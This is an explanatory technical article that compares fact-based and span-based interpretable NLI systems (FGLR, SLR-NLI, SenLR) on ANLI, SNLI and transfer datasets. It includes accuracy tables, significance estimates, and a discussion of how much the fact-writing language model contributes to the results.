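The entailment detector gets no training on contradiction pairs. *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (Popovič and Färber, 2025), which adopted the same rules for a later system, explains that when one fact contradicts the hypothesis, others may still agree with it. Suppose the *Ottawa Sun* list also included an undated fact, that the Toronto company bought the paper. A target of 0 would train the detector to give this fact a low score, even though it supports everything in the hypothesis except the date.

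The reason for leaving out the entailment target is more practical than logical. An undated fact doesn't entail the whole hypothesis, and if the facts are consistent with each other, one cannot entail a claim that another contradicts. A target of 0 would therefore be logically sound, but accuracy fell marginally when Stacey and colleagues tried it. Leaving the target out is also safe at test time, because an accidental entailment score cannot change the answer once any fact has a contradiction score above 0.5.

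### FactAI, SenAI and SenLR

Stacey and colleagues compared FGLR with three systems that use the same test-time rules. The systems differ in how they split the premise and in whether the model that labels the pieces was trained on such pieces.

| | Labels come from an ordinary NLI model trained on full premises | Labels come from a model trained on the pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Premise split into generated facts | FactAI | FGLR |
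| Premise split into its own sentences | SenAI | SenLR |

FactAI and SenAI use the same DeBERTa-base model, which Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned on ANLI in the standard way. The model was trained on whole passages but classifies short statements at test time, which may explain why it labelled the 2015 purchase a contradiction. SenLR applies FGLR's detectors and losses to sentences.

The table doesn't show two other differences between FactAI and FGLR. The standard version of FactAI doesn't receive the hypothesis-conditioned fact. FGLR's DeBERTa encoder starts from the weights of the fine-tuned ordinary model, which gave marginally better results, so it has trained on full premises before training on facts. Any of these advantages could explain a higher score for FGLR.

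Splitting a premise into its own sentences doesn't require a language model and can't introduce invented information. But the sentences are longer than generated facts, with an average of 3.0 per premise. *Logical Reasoning for Natural Language Inference Using Generated Facts as Atoms*, an earlier version of the paper by Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2023), reports that 14.5 percent of premises are a single long sentence, so splitting them into sentences explains nothing. Sentences also depend on their neighbours. The *Ottawa Sun* passage mentions the 1988 purchase in a sentence that calls the newspaper only "it", whereas GPT-3's fact names the newspaper. Stacey and colleagues tried replacing pronouns with the names they stood for before splitting the text, but accuracy didn't improve.

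### Splitting the hypothesis instead

FGLR adapts SLR-NLI, the span-based system that four of the same researchers presented in *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models*. SLR-NLI keeps the premise whole and makes roughly one span for each noun phrase in the hypothesis. In one example, the premise is that a man in a black wetsuit is walking out of the water. The hypothesis adds that he is carrying a surfboard. SLR-NLI splits it into four spans:

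- "a man"
- "in a wetsuit"
- "walks out of the water"
- "carrying a surfboard"

The premise supports the first three spans but doesn't mention a surfboard, so the model labels the last one neutral and answers "neutral" overall.

In SLR-NLI, BERT encodes the premise with one span of the hypothesis at a time, and the rest of the hypothesis is masked. SLR-NLI uses the same formulas as FGLR for the scores and both losses, except that it adds the losses without a weight λ and has a neutral detector in place of the entailment detector. If any span has a contradiction score above 0.5, the answer is contradiction. Otherwise, if any span has a neutral score above 0.5, the answer is neutral. If neither applies, the answer is entailment.

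SLR-NLI also scores combinations of neighbouring spans, since the meaning of a phrase may depend on the one before it. During training, the model began to rely on these longer spans, which give less precise explanations. When the researchers hid them in 10 percent of training examples, the accuracy of individual span labels, judged against human-written explanations, rose from 84.8 to 87.9 percent. The model learned to label spans without being trained on any span labels, which is further evidence that a loss based on the maximum can teach a model to make decisions about parts.

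ANLI's hypotheses are single sentences, so Stacey and colleagues split the longer premises instead, and this changed the rules.

### Why the rules reverse

A hypothesis is a set of claims that must all hold. If it consists of parts h_1 to h_n, then

the premise entails the hypothesis ⇔ the premise entails every h_i

One unsupported part, such as the surfboard, is enough to rule out entailment. SLR-NLI therefore checks for an unsupported part and predicts entailment if it finds none.

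A premise is a set of claims that the reader may assume, and most of them can be irrelevant. If it consists of facts f_1 to f_m, then

some f_i entails the hypothesis ⇒ the premise entails the hypothesis

Adding more facts cannot undo an entailment. FGLR therefore looks for a fact that succeeds, and answers "neutral" if it finds none.

An example from Stacey and colleagues shows why SLR-NLI's older rules would not work for FGLR. The premise is about the British jeweller Ernest Jones, and the hypothesis is that its first store opened on the continent of Europe. Only one of six facts, that the first store opened in Oxford Street, London, entails the hypothesis. The others cover matters such as diamonds and the parent company. FGLR correctly answers "entailment", but under SLR-NLI's rules a single neutral fact about diamonds would make the answer "neutral". FGLR's rule would not work for SLR-NLI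 either. If one entailed span were enough for an answer of "entailment", the words "a man" would establish that the man in the wetsuit was carrying a surfboard.

Both systems use the same rule for contradiction. Contradiction is symmetric, so if any part of either text contradicts the whole of the other, the two texts cannot both be true. *NLI under the Microscope* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025) gives an example in which the hypothesis is split into six parts. The premise is that a father and daughter are riding a lawn mower, and the hypothesis is that two men are cutting grass by hand. The premise entails four of the parts, including that there are two people and that they are cutting grass. It contradicts the other two, that both people are men and that they work by hand, so the answer is contradiction.

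Neither set of rules covers every case. Suppose a premise is that Ann ordered soup or salad but not both. It doesn't settle whether she ordered soup or whether she ordered salad, but it contradicts the claim that she ordered both. SLR-NLI can detect the contradiction only if it scores a combination of spans. FGLR has a similar problem when facts from the premise must be combined. If one fact gives the year a shop opened and another gives the number of years it stayed open, neither fact alone entails the year it closed.

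### When one label is wrong

Rules that let a single fact decide the answer are also sensitive to a single mistake. Suppose a model wrongly labels each harmless fact as a contradiction 3 percent of the time, independently of the others. In a list of seven harmless facts, the chance of at least one false contradiction is 1 − 0.97⁷, or about 19 percent. Longer lists are less likely to omit something, but they give the model more chances to make this mistake.

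Tests with split hypotheses show how much such errors matter. Srikanth and Rudinger asked six language models to label 1,000 SNLI pairs, then to label the parts of each hypothesis. Every model was less accurate when the answer was derived from the parts. GPT-4o scored 88.5 percent on whole pairs and 81.9 percent from the parts. *Atomic-SNLI* (Huang, 2026) found that strict rules made models answer "contradiction" too often and "entailment" too rarely, as one would expect if one part wrongly labeled "contradiction" decides the answer.

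Huang's remedy adds up each label's probabilities over all the parts and chooses the label with the highest total. One mistake then matters less, but the user can no longer point to a single part that determined the answer. The remedy would also work badly for a split premise. In the Ernest Jones example, five neutral facts would outweigh the one about Oxford Street.

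## Does the fact-based model match the same transformer reading the full text?

On SNLI, logic-based models trailed BERT's accuracy by almost 10 points in 2020 and by less than half a point in 2022. On the harder ANLI, FGLR with BERT-base or DeBERTa-base is about 2 points more accurate than the same transformer reading the full text. With DeBERTa-large, it is 0.4 points less accurate.

### Closing the gap on SNLI

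Before SLR-NLI, researchers had tried several ways of deriving SNLI labels by logical rules. Feng and colleagues (2020) predicted one of seven logical relations for each word of the hypothesis. Wu and colleagues (2021) predicted one of the three NLI labels for each span, and Feng and colleagues (2022) predicted one of the seven relations for each span. *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* compares all three methods with BERT and SLR-NLI.

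| System | SNLI accuracy (%) | Difference from BERT |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, full text | 90.77 | – |
| Feng and colleagues (2020) | 81.20 | −9.57 |
| Wu and colleagues (2021) | 84.53 | −6.24 |
| Feng and colleagues (2022) | 87.80 | −2.97 |
| SLR-NLI | 90.33 | −0.44 |
| SLR-NLI with human explanations | 90.49 | −0.28 |

Only SLR-NLI's gap clearly measures the accuracy lost by making the model interpretable, because SLR-NLI uses BERT as its base model. The 2022 system, for example, uses GPT-2, so its 2.97-point gap also reflects the difference in base models.

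Missing information probably doesn't explain the 2021 system's loss of accuracy. Its classifier received the whole premise and hypothesis along with each span, yet it was almost 6 points less accurate than SLR-NLI, which hides the rest of the hypothesis. The SLR-NLI paper attributes the difference to its training method, including the separate detectors for neutral and contradiction spans.

SNLI's test set has roughly 10,000 pairs, so a gap of 0.44 points is about 44 pairs. Training on human explanations, which highlight the important words in each hypothesis, narrowed the gap further. With DeBERTa-base and the same explanations, SLR-NLI scored 91.48 percent and the full-text model scored 91.65 percent.

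This near-tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because splitting the text into spans doesn't remove SNLI's shortcuts. If negation in a hypothesis tends to signal contradiction, so does a span that contains the negation. The SLR-NLI paper acknowledges that such word-level biases may still influence its model.

A logic-based system can also beat BERT when a dataset suits it. In SICK, a dataset of about 10,000 sentence pairs, many sentences are copies of another with a word or two changed. Chen and colleagues (2021) designed a system to bridge such small differences, and it scored 90.3 percent, compared with 85.5 for BERT and 85.4 for SLR-NLI. The same approach doesn't work on SNLI, where the two sentences in a pair differ much more.

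### Training on 1,000 examples

If a readable structure reduces estimation error, it should help most when training data are scarce. The SLR-NLI paper tests this by training on only 1,000 examples from SNLI or SICK, then evaluating on other datasets as well. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

| Test set | BERT, trained on SNLI | SLR-NLI with explanations, trained on SNLI | BERT, trained on SICK | SLR-NLI, trained on SICK |
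|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 73.9 | 74.1 | 38.2 | 46.9 |
| SNLI-hard | 59.3 | 59.5 | 38.3 | 44.6 |
| MNLI matched | 48.5 | 54.8 | 39.7 | 46.5 |
| MNLI mismatched | 49.2 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 47.9 |
| SICK | 52.2 | 52.2 | 81.1 | 81.3 |
| HANS | 50.3 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.6 |

SNLI-hard contains the SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. The two MNLI sets cover genres that appear in MNLI's training data (matched) and genres that don't (mismatched).

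SLR-NLI was about as accurate as BERT on the dataset it trained on, but 6 to 8 points more accurate on MNLI. In the SNLI training runs, SLR-NLI also learned from human explanations that BERT did not see, which may account for some of its gain. SICK has no such explanations, so training on SICK gives a fairer comparison, and SLR-NLI still beat BERT by 6 to 9 points on SNLI and MNLI. When trained on only 100 SNLI examples, SLR-NLI also improved on SNLI itself, by 18 percent relative to BERT's score.

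HANS is the exception. It has 30,000 pairs, generated from templates to catch models that rely on word overlap. In one pair, the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor." The premise contains every word of the hypothesis but doesn't entail it. HANS has only two labels, so chance is 50%, and all four scores are close to that. Splitting the hypothesis doesn't help, because the answer depends on who paid whom, which a short span such as "the doctor" doesn't show.

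### Results on ANLI with three base models

The SLR-NLI researchers predicted that their method would do poorly on datasets with longer hypotheses, such as ANLI. It did do poorly on ANLI, but hypothesis length is probably not the reason. According to *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, hypotheses average 10.3 words in ANLI and 10.4 in MNLI, while premises average 55.6 words in ANLI and 19.5 in MNLI.

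Stacey and colleagues tested spans, sentences and generated facts on ANLI with three base models. Each score in the table is the average of ten runs over all three rounds.

| Base model | Full text | Spans (SLR-NLI) | Sentences (SenLR) | Facts (FGLR) | FGLR minus full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 48.1 | 45.4 | 49.2 | 50.1 | +2.0 |
| DeBERTa-base | 58.5 | 53.0 | 59.1 | 60.7 | +2.2 |
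| DeBERTa-large | 68.1 | 64.1 | 67.5 | 67.7 | −0.4 |

SLR-NLI, which keeps the long premise whole, scores 2.7 to 5.5 points below the full-text model. With DeBERTa-large, memory limits also meant training it on about 11 percent fewer examples. SenLR follows the same pattern as FGLR, differing from the full-text model by +1.1, +0.6 and −0.6 points. So splitting a premise into its own sentences is enough to stay within about a point of the full-text model.

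FGLR's lead with DeBERTa-base depends on the hypothesis-conditioned facts. Without them, FGLR scores 58.4 percent. Its larger advantage over SenLR is on round 3.

| Base model | System | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Full text | 54.1 | 45.7 | 45.0 |
| | SenLR | 56.1 | 46.6 | 45.7 |
| | FGLR | 58.4 | 46.0 | 46.6 |
| DeBERTa-base | Full text | 71.2 | 54.0 | 51.7 |
| | SenLR | 71.5 | 55.0 | 52.3 |
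| | FGLR | 71.8 | 56.1 | 55.3 |
| DeBERTa-large | Full text | 78.3 | 66.5 | 61.7 |
| | SenLR | 76.7 | 64.8 | 62.0 |
| | FGLR | 76.2 | 64.8 | 63.1 |

### Does the advantage disappear as the base model improves?

It is reasonable to expect this because all three base models used the same GPT-3 facts, and so lacked whatever details those facts left out. A strong full-text model can use those details, which a weak one may miss anyway. A strong model also benefits less from having GPT-3 break up a long passage or spell out an inference.

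The scores only partly fit this explanation. Full-text accuracy rose by more than 10 points from BERT-base to DeBERTa-base, but FGLR's advantage didn't shrink until DeBERTa-large, where it disappeared. The pattern also differs between rounds. Across the three models, FGLR's difference from the full text falls steadily on round 1, from +4.3 to +0.6 to −2.1 points, but on round 3 it rises from +1.6 to +3.6 and then falls to +1.4.

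Three base models are too few to establish a trend, particularly because they differ in more than strength. BERT-base and DeBERTa-base have different designs and pretraining, and DeBERTa-large has about 304 million parameters to DeBERTa-base's 184 million. The differences of +2.0, +2.2 and −0.4 could reflect a steady decline in the fact-based model's advantage, a sudden drop above some level of accuracy, or something specific to DeBERTa-large. A better test would use five or six sizes of one model family, first with the same facts and then with facts from a stronger generator. If the new facts restored the advantage, then the original facts were limiting the fact-based model's accuracy.

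### Could the differences be chance?

In Stacey and colleagues' ten runs with DeBERTa-base, the standard deviation was 0.66 points for the full-text model and 0.54 for FGLR. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√(0.66²/10 + 0.54²/10) = 0.27 points

FGLR's lead of 2.2 points is about eight times its standard error, so lucky runs can't explain it. SenLR's lead of 0.6 points is only about twice its standard error, so it is much less certain. If DeBERTa-large varies as much from run to run as DeBERTa-base, FGLR's 0.4-point deficit with DeBERTa-large could be due to chance.

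Repeated runs don't address a second source of error. All ten use the same 3,200 test items, and another 3,200 items from the same source would give somewhat different scores. For a single model with 60 percent accuracy, the standard error from this sampling is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 3,200) = 0.87 points

The error in a difference between two models depends on how often they succeed on different items. Let d be the share of items that exactly one of them gets right, and g the difference in accuracy. Then

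standard error = √((d − g²) / 3,200)

FGLR's 2.2-point lead with DeBERTa-base is probably real, although it amounts to only about 70 test items. If the two models' errors were unrelated, exactly one model would be right on about 48 percent of items. The standard error would then be 1.2 points, and the lead would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. But FGLR starts from the full-text model's weights, so the two probably fail on many of the same items. If exactly one is right on 20 percent of items, the standard error is 0.79 points and the lead is 2.8 times as large. Averaging over ten runs reduces this error further. With DeBERTa-large, FGLR trails by 13 items.

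Single rounds have only 1,000 or 1,200 items, so their standard errors are larger. With the same d of 20 percent, they are 1.3 points on round 3 and 1.4 on round 1. FGLR's 3.6-point lead on round 3 with DeBERTa-base is still unlikely to be sampling noise, but its 2.1-point deficit on round 1 with DeBERTa-large could be.

The significance marks in Stacey and colleagues' tables compare FGLR with FactAI and SenLR with SenAI, so they don't show whether FGLR or SenLR differs significantly from the full-text model. With DeBERTa-large, for example, the p < 0.01 mark on FGLR's 67.7 percent refers to the comparison with FactAI's 62.2 percent, and the full-text model scored higher than both. For the comparison with the full-text model, readers have only the averages and, for DeBERTa-base, the spread over runs.

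Uneven tuning is a less likely explanation. Stacey and colleagues tried the same 18 learning rates for each kind of model and chose FGLR's fact-generation method on validation data, not on the test set. FGLR did have one extra setting to tune, the weight λ in its loss.

### Transfer to ConTRoL, RTE and WNLI

Stacey and colleagues also took the models they had trained on ANLI and tested them on three other datasets.

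- ConTRoL uses long passages from verbal reasoning tests of the kind that employers use in recruitment. Many of its questions require combining information from different parts of a passage. Stacey and colleagues kept only premises under 2,000 characters, so that the full-text model would not have to cut any off.
- RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) collects pairs from a series of research competitions. Its two labels are entailment and not entailment. It isn't entirely new to a model trained on ANLI, because Nie and colleagues took some of their round 3 premises from RTE's training data.
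- WNLI (Winograd NLI) tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. A typical premise is that the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big. The hypothesis that the trophy is too big follows, and the hypothesis that the suitcase is too big does not.

| Base model | System | ConTRoL | RTE | WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Full text | 47.3 | 71.2 | 49.0 |
| | SenLR | 46.9 | 71.5 | 44.1 |
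| | FGLR | 44.4 | 71.6 | 55.8 |
| DeBERTa-base | Full text | 53.7 | 85.0 | 59.6 |
| | SenLR | 53.4 | 83.7 | 53.8 |
| | FGLR | 49.1 | 80.8 | 70.7 |
| DeBERTa-large | Full text | 56.0 | 90.4 | 68.9 |
| | SenLR | 56.3 | 86.3 | 64.5 |
| | FGLR | 52.7 | 82.0 | 77.0 |

FGLR loses 2.9 to 4.6 points on ConTRoL. Its rules don't let it combine facts, which should hurt on this dataset. But SenLR can't combine sentences either, and it stays within half a point of the full-text model. Sentences keep more information together than facts do and, unlike facts, can't leave out any of the text. Either difference could explain why FGLR does worse than SenLR here.

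On RTE, FGLR does worse relative to the full-text model as the base model gets stronger. It gains 0.4 points with BERT-base but loses 4.2 with DeBERTa-base and 8.4 with DeBERTa-large. These results are better evidence than the ANLI scores that strong models lose more accuracy from an interpretable step. SenLR's differences show the same pattern (+0.3, −1.3 and −4.1), so poorly written facts can't be the whole cause.

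FGLR gains 6.8 to 11.1 points on WNLI, but the dataset is tiny. Its development set has 71 pairs and its test set has 146, so an 11-point gain is about 8 pairs in the first or 16 in the second. Several pairs also share nearly the same sentence, which leaves even fewer independent tests. Ten training runs don't solve this, since every run is evaluated on the same pairs.

GPT-3.5-turbo generated the facts for RTE and WNLI because the earlier GPT-3 models were no longer available, and it may also have done most of the reasoning. If it turned the example above into the fact "The trophy is too big," it had already resolved the pronoun, which is the whole task. DeBERTa then only had to match two nearly identical sentences. The other scores support this explanation. FactAI, with no training on facts, scored 74.6 percent on WNLI with DeBERTa-base and 78.7 with DeBERTa-large, both higher than FGLR.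 SenLR, whose sentences keep their pronouns, did worse than the full-text model with every base model.

Stacey and colleagues also reversed the direction of transfer by training DeBERTa-base on ConTRoL instead of ANLI. The full-text model answered "entailment" every time and scored 39.2 percent on ConTRoL, while FGLR scored 47.8 percent. Like the low-data results for SLR-NLI, this suggests that judging small pieces can make a hard task easier to learn. But this full-text model is a poor baseline because it never learned the task, and the full-text model trained on ANLI had scored 53.7 percent on the same dataset.

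### How accurate are black-box models on ANLI now?

Stacey and colleagues also compared FGLR with large language models from 2023. FGLR with DeBERTa-base scored 60.7 percent, narrowly beating GPT-3.5-turbo (59.4) and LLaMA 2 70B (59.0). However, FGLR had been trained on ANLI, while the other models were given only a few worked examples in the prompt.

Some newer models have passed FGLR's best score. The table includes the two 2026 results that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report for Qwen3.8-27B and Grok 4.7.

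| Model | Adaptation to the task | ANLI data | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGLR with DeBERTa-large | Fine-tuning | All rounds | 67.7 |
| FGLR with DeBERTa-large | Fine-tuning | R3 | 63.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (base model) | Examples in the prompt | R3, development set | Below 70 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24 examples in the prompt | R3 | 66.8 (macro-F1) |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Fine-tuning | All rounds | 60.6 |
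| Qwen3.8-27B | None | All rounds | 75.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | None, reasons before answering | Subset of 400 items | 77.9 |

The Llama result comes from *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), which tested six base models from the Llama and Mistral families. All of them did poorly on ANLI without examples. A single example helped a great deal, and more than three or four added little. *Lost in Inference* also checked whether the test items had appeared in the models' pretraining data. Almost every ANLI item shared a run of eight tokens with that data, probably because the premises come from public texts such as Wikipedia, but there was no convincing evidence that this overlap raised the scores.

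Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested six open models on round 3. They report macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results over the three labels. It is usually close to accuracy when the labels are balanced, as they are in ANLI. Without examples, the models scored between 45.5 and 61.5. With examples, Gemma 3 27B scored highest, at 66.8, but this is its best result from several prompt settings, so it probably overstates the model's performance slightly. The three smallest models, with about 4 billion parameters each, had best scores between 50.4 and 53.2. FGLR with DeBERTa-base scored 55.3 on the same round, but it was trained on ANLI's training set.

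DeBERTa-large is still a strong baseline among small fine-tuned models. Boufouss and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B on the full text and got 70.4, 57.2 and 55.3 percent on the three rounds, in a single run. The average, weighted by the number of test items, is 60.6 percent, well below the 68.1 percent of DeBERTa-large, which is older and smaller.

Training models to reason before they answer has also raised scores. In *Pushing the boundary on Natural Language Inference*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers it reaches. The largest model beat the best published results on 7 of 11 adversarial test sets. It beat all 11 when they replaced the previous best system's published scores with the much lower scores they got when they tried to reproduce it. These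 models write a readable explanation before answering, but they still see the full premise, so their answers don't have to depend on the explanation alone, whereas FGLR's answer depends on its facts.

Qwen3.8-27B is 7.5 points more accurate than the best version of FGLR, but this gap doesn't measure the accuracy lost to interpretability, because Qwen3.8-27B has about 90 times as many parameters as DeBERTa-large and benefits from several more years of progress. Measuring that loss for Qwen3.8-27B would require a version of it that judges one fact at a time.

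### How reliable are ANLI's labels?

Perfect accuracy on ANLI is unrealistic because people disagree about some of the labels. Adversarial collection makes this worse, because when a writer misjudges a hypothesis and the model gets it right, the result looks like a model error. In rounds 2 and 3, Nie and colleagues' checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors.

Some doubtful items still passed this check. One passage defines a melee weapon as a weapon for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The hypothesis is that melee weapons are good for both kinds of combat. The writer and two checkers chose "contradiction", but another checker chose "neutral", which is defensible because the passage doesn't say that melee weapons are useless at a distance.

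Another label is out of date. The premise describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film, and the hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. The official label is entailment, which was right when the worker wrote it in 2019. In 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that takes the date into account would be marked wrong.

Nie and colleagues measured agreement on the test sets with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.74, 0.67 and 0.68 on the three rounds, compared with 0.70 for SNLI. With three equally common labels, a kappa of 0.68 means that any two of the three people who first labelled an item (the writer and two checkers) agreed about 79 percent of the time. An item stayed in the test set only if at least one of the two checkers backed the writer. When one checker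 dissented, only one of the three possible pairs agreed. So

1 − ⅔ × (share of items with a dissenter) = 0.79

and the share is about 31 percent. In roughly three out of ten items, then, one checker rejected the official label before a third person confirmed it.

A checker's disagreement with a label doesn't prove the label wrong, since checkers make mistakes too. More labels per item would help separate mistakes from real ambiguity. The ChaosNLI dataset provides 100 human labels per item for parts of SNLI and MNLI, but not for ANLI. When Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B had got wrong, they found some room for interpretation in every one. In one item, the premise is "you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit" and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. Of 100 people, 69 labelled this a contradiction and 31 labelled it neutral, which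 was also the model's answer.

Wrong labels are unlikely to have produced FGLR's lead over the full-text model. Both systems are scored against the same labels, and random errors in them would shrink a real difference rather than create one. Wrong labels matter more for judging how much room for improvement is left. Individual checkers matched the writer's label 86.1, 84.6 and 83.9 percent of the time in the three rounds, about 7 points above Grok 4.7's score. A new group of people would probably match the official labels less often than that, because the checkers' votes helped decide which items stayed in the test set.

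## Which facts matter, and how much of the gain comes from the model that writes them?

With DeBERTa-base, FGLR is about as accurate as the same transformer reading the full text, unless it receives one extra fact at test time, which makes it clearly more accurate. A stronger language model writes that fact after seeing the hypothesis, and may do part of the inference itself.

### Four ways to write the facts

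FGLR evaluates each fact separately, so it needs one fact that is enough on its own to determine the answer. Stacey and colleagues tried several ways to ensure it gets one.

- One list: GPT-3 lists the facts in the premise.
- Two lists: GPT-3 writes a second list from a prompt with different worked examples, and FGLR labels the facts in both.
- Extended list: the prompt shows incomplete lists along with the facts missing from them, and GPT-3 then looks for gaps in its own list.
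- Hypothesis-conditioned fact: the prompt includes the hypothesis and asks for one fact from the premise that would help to verify it.

One premise is about *Aspects of Andrew Lloyd Webber*, an album by the Australian singer Marina Prior, and the hypothesis is that the album hit number 23 in 1992. GPT-3's first list has three facts: the album came out in November 1992, it peaked at number 23 on the Australian chart, and it went gold. The second list adds the singer's name, and the extension adds the Melbourne Symphony Orchestra. None of this helps, because the date and the chart position are still in separate facts and neither entails the hypothesis alone. The hypothesis-conditioned fact puts them in one sentence. (Even that sentence doesn't strictly entail the hypothesis, since an album released in November could have peaked in January.)

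The table gives test accuracy with DeBERTa-base, averaged over ten runs.

| Facts available at test time | R1 | R2 | R3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 69.6 | 54.4 | 52.4 | 58.4 |
| Extended list | 69.4 | 54.4 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| Two lists | 69.9 | 55.4 | 52.9 | 59.0 |
| One list and a conditioned fact (FGLR) | 71.8 | 56.1 | 55.3 | 60.7 |
| Two lists and a conditioned fact | 70.9 | 56.1 | 55.0 | 60.3 |
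| Extended list and a conditioned fact | 71.4 | 55.8 | 55.6 | 60.6 |
| None (full text) | 71.2 | 54.0 | 51.7 | 58.5 |

### Why longer lists help so little

A second list adds 0.6 points and an extended list adds nothing. Once FGLR has the conditioned fact, more list facts seem to hurt slightly, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance. This may be because each additional fact is another opportunity for a false contradiction.

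Stacey and colleagues blame the extended list's poor result on hallucinations, meaning facts that GPT-3 invented. A prompt that asks for missing facts probably encourages this, because it asks for more facts even when the list is already complete. If an invented date contradicts the hypothesis, FGLR predicts "contradiction" even when the premise supports the hypothesis.

This problem may be much smaller with newer models. The lists came from text-curie-001, an early and fairly weak GPT-3 model. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a fact-checking method for veterinary answers, examined 120 text segments that a model had split into claims. It found no hallucinations or omissions, but 11 segments had other problems, most of them minor, such as a slight change of meaning. Another remedy, recommended by *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024), is to check each statement against the original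 text and delete any that the text doesn't support. With that paper's own splitting method, the filter removed an average of only 1.2 of 43.5 statements.

### What the lists leave out

Stacey and colleagues also reviewed the facts for 100 validation examples. No single fact implied the whole hypothesis in 21 percent of cases, or in 46 percent without the conditioned fact. These percentages presumably refer to pairs labelled entailment, since no fact should imply a hypothesis that is neutral or false. If a third of the 100 examples were entailment pairs, each percentage is based on about 33 cases, and the true rate could easily be 10 or 30 percent instead of 21.

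Some gaps are subtle. One hypothesis is that Shostakovich may have been lying about his life in his book. The relevant fact is that some people consider *Testimony* a fabrication, but it leaves out that *Testimony* is Shostakovich's book. Someone who has read the premise might not notice the gap, but FGLR receives each fact without the premise.

The audit gives a rough limit on how accurate a fact-based model could be. About a third of ANLI pairs are entailments. Suppose a perfect labeller answered "neutral" whenever no single fact implied the hypothesis. It would lose about 0.46 × ⅓, or 15 points, with one list, and 0.21 × ⅓, or 7 points, with the conditioned fact as well. Its accuracy would be at most 85 percent in the first case and 93 percent in the second, and lower if some contradictions also depend on several facts. FGLR with DeBERTa-base scores 60.7 percent, so mistakes in labelling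 the facts probably reduce its accuracy far more than gaps in the list do. The gaps would matter more with a better labeller.

The conditioned fact filled the gap in about a quarter of the entailment cases, or roughly 8 percent of all pairs, yet it raised accuracy by only 2.3 points. FGLR may already have been getting many of these pairs right for the wrong reason, because Stacey and colleagues found that it often labels a fact as entailment when the fact only makes the hypothesis likely.

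### The fact written with the hypothesis in view

Without the conditioned fact, FGLR scores 58.4 percent and the full-text model scores 58.5, so FGLR's whole 2.2-point lead depends on that fact. The model that wrote it, text-davinci-003, was given the hypothesis and is stronger than text-curie-001, which wrote the other facts without seeing the hypothesis. Stacey and colleagues switched models because writing a fact for a particular hypothesis proved harder than listing facts.

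The fact is about as useful to a model that has never trained on facts. Adding it to FactAI raised accuracy by 2.5 points, from 54.9 to 57.4 percent.

The loss in accuracy from interpretability should therefore be measured on the runs in which the model writing the facts saw only the premise. In those runs, accuracy is 0.1 points lower with one list of facts than without facts, and 0.5 points higher with two. If the spread over runs is similar to FGLR's, the 0.5-point gain is just under twice its standard error, so it could be chance. This is still a good result for interpretable models, since DeBERTa-base loses almost no accuracy by working from a weak model's list of facts. But it isn't good evidence that using facts makes a model more accurate.

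The loss in accuracy from interpretability may be larger for DeBERTa-large, which was 0.4 points less accurate with facts than with the full text even though it had the conditioned fact. Stacey and colleagues ran this ablation only with DeBERTa-base. If the fact also adds about 2 points to the larger model's accuracy, the loss is closer to 2.5 points. But a stronger labeller might depend less on the extra fact, and would then lose less accuracy.

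### Has the writer already done part of the inference?

The model that writes the facts at least selects what matters. In the *Ottawa Sun* example, the conditioned fact nearly repeats the listed fact that mentions the 1988 purchase. It adds no information about the newspaper, but to choose it, the model had to work out which detail of the passage bears on the hypothesis. That is a real part of the task on ANLI, where most of a long premise is irrelevant.

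In the album example, the model that wrote the facts also combined two of them, which FGLR's rules cannot do. Stacey and colleagues intended this. They asked for a single fact so that it would contain all the relevant information.

The model that writes the facts could also determine the answer. If it predicts that the premise supports the hypothesis and restates the hypothesis as a fact, DeBERTa has almost nothing left to work out, as with the pronouns in WNLI, and answers "entailment". If that prediction is wrong, FGLR will probably repeat the mistake, and the user will see a clear but false explanation. The instruction to list only facts stated in the premise discourages this but can't rule it out.

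Stacey and colleagues left conditioned facts out of training, partly to save money and partly so that FGLR could not learn wording that gives away the label, such as "only" if the model writing the facts used it mostly when the hypothesis was false. This precaution helps with such wording, but not with facts that restate the hypothesis, because any competent NLI model gives a high entailment score to a copy.

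The model that writes the facts can help in this way even if it isn't more accurate overall than the classifier, as long as the two make different mistakes. ANLI's annotators chose hypotheses that fooled BERT and RoBERTa, so a model from another family may find some of them easier. GPT-3.5-turbo, a relative of text-davinci-003, beats the full-text DeBERTa-base by 4.2 points on round 3, where the conditioned fact also adds the most, 2.9 points. But the fact adds 2.2 points on round 1, where GPT-3.5-turbo does worse than DeBERTa-base, so this is only weak evidence that the fact-writing model's own judgement produces the gain.

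### The control that failed to train

Stacey and colleagues tested whether the generated facts contain useful information that DeBERTa-base lacks. They appended the facts to the premise and hypothesis in the ordinary model's input. If the facts contained such information, this model should have improved as well.

It averaged 33.4 percent over ten runs, about the same as guessing. Stacey and colleagues report that the model did not converge, meaning it never learned the task. They suggest that the comparison between FGLR and the full-text model is therefore likely to be fair.

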